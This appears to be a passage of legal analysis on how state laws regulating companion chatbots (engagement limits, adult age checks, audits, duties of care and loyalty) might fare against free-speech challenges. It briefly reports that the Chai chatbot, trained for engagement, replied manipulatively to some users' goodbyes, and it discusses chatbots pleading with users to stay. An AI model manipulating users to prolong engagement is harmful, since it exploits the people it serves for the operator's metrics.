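The state would also need evidence that the limit helps users. An operator could cite Chai as counter-evidence, because it had trained for engagement but replied manipulatively to relatively few goodbyes. A narrow ban on rewarding a chatbot for the minutes a user stays after saying goodbye would be easier to defend than a ban on optimising for engagement, because people also spend longer with a chatbot they find useful.

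### Age checks for adults

The *Paxton* ruling allows age checks for explicit material, but it also reaffirms that a state may not keep from adults what is unsuitable only for children. New York comes close to doing so, because a chatbot there can't offer opinions to an adult who hasn't passed an age check. Those opinions aren't obscene even for children, so the state can't easily call the burden on adults incidental.

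New York could cite Ohio's victory, but Ohio's law requires parental approval for a child's account and doesn't change what adults can read. A law more likely to survive a free-speech challenge would keep New York's privacy safeguards but require age checks only for explicit sexual role-play.

### Audits and legal duties

An audit compels a company to speak, at least to the state. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, because it forced them to give opinions on a disputed question. SB 1119 calls for operators to assess the risk of severe psychological harm, so it is open to a similar challenge. Audits would be easier to defend if auditors reported measurements, such as how many of 1,000 test goodbyes the chatbot answered with a plea to stay, and left the regulator to judge them.

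The reasoning in *Chiles* is more favorable to a duty of care than the result. Colorado had compared its law to malpractice suits, but the Supreme Court distinguished them because a patient must prove that the professional's breach of duty caused an injury, and can sometimes consent to unusual treatment. These limits leave room for speech. A duty that injured users enforce in court with similar proof should therefore be safer than one that lets officials fine an operator for an unwise reply. It would be safer still if it concerned testing and monitoring, because a court could then find an operator careless without deciding what the chatbot should have said.

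A duty of loyalty can't rely on the same reasoning, because an operator can be disloyal without injuring anyone. *Chiles* also requires evidence of a specific tradition, and companion chatbots are too new to have one, though the duty's supporters would point out that courts have policed trustees and lawyers for centuries. Judges would probably be most receptive to a duty that covered only self-dealing, such as secretly taking money for a recommendation, because they could enforce it without deciding what a loyal friend would say.
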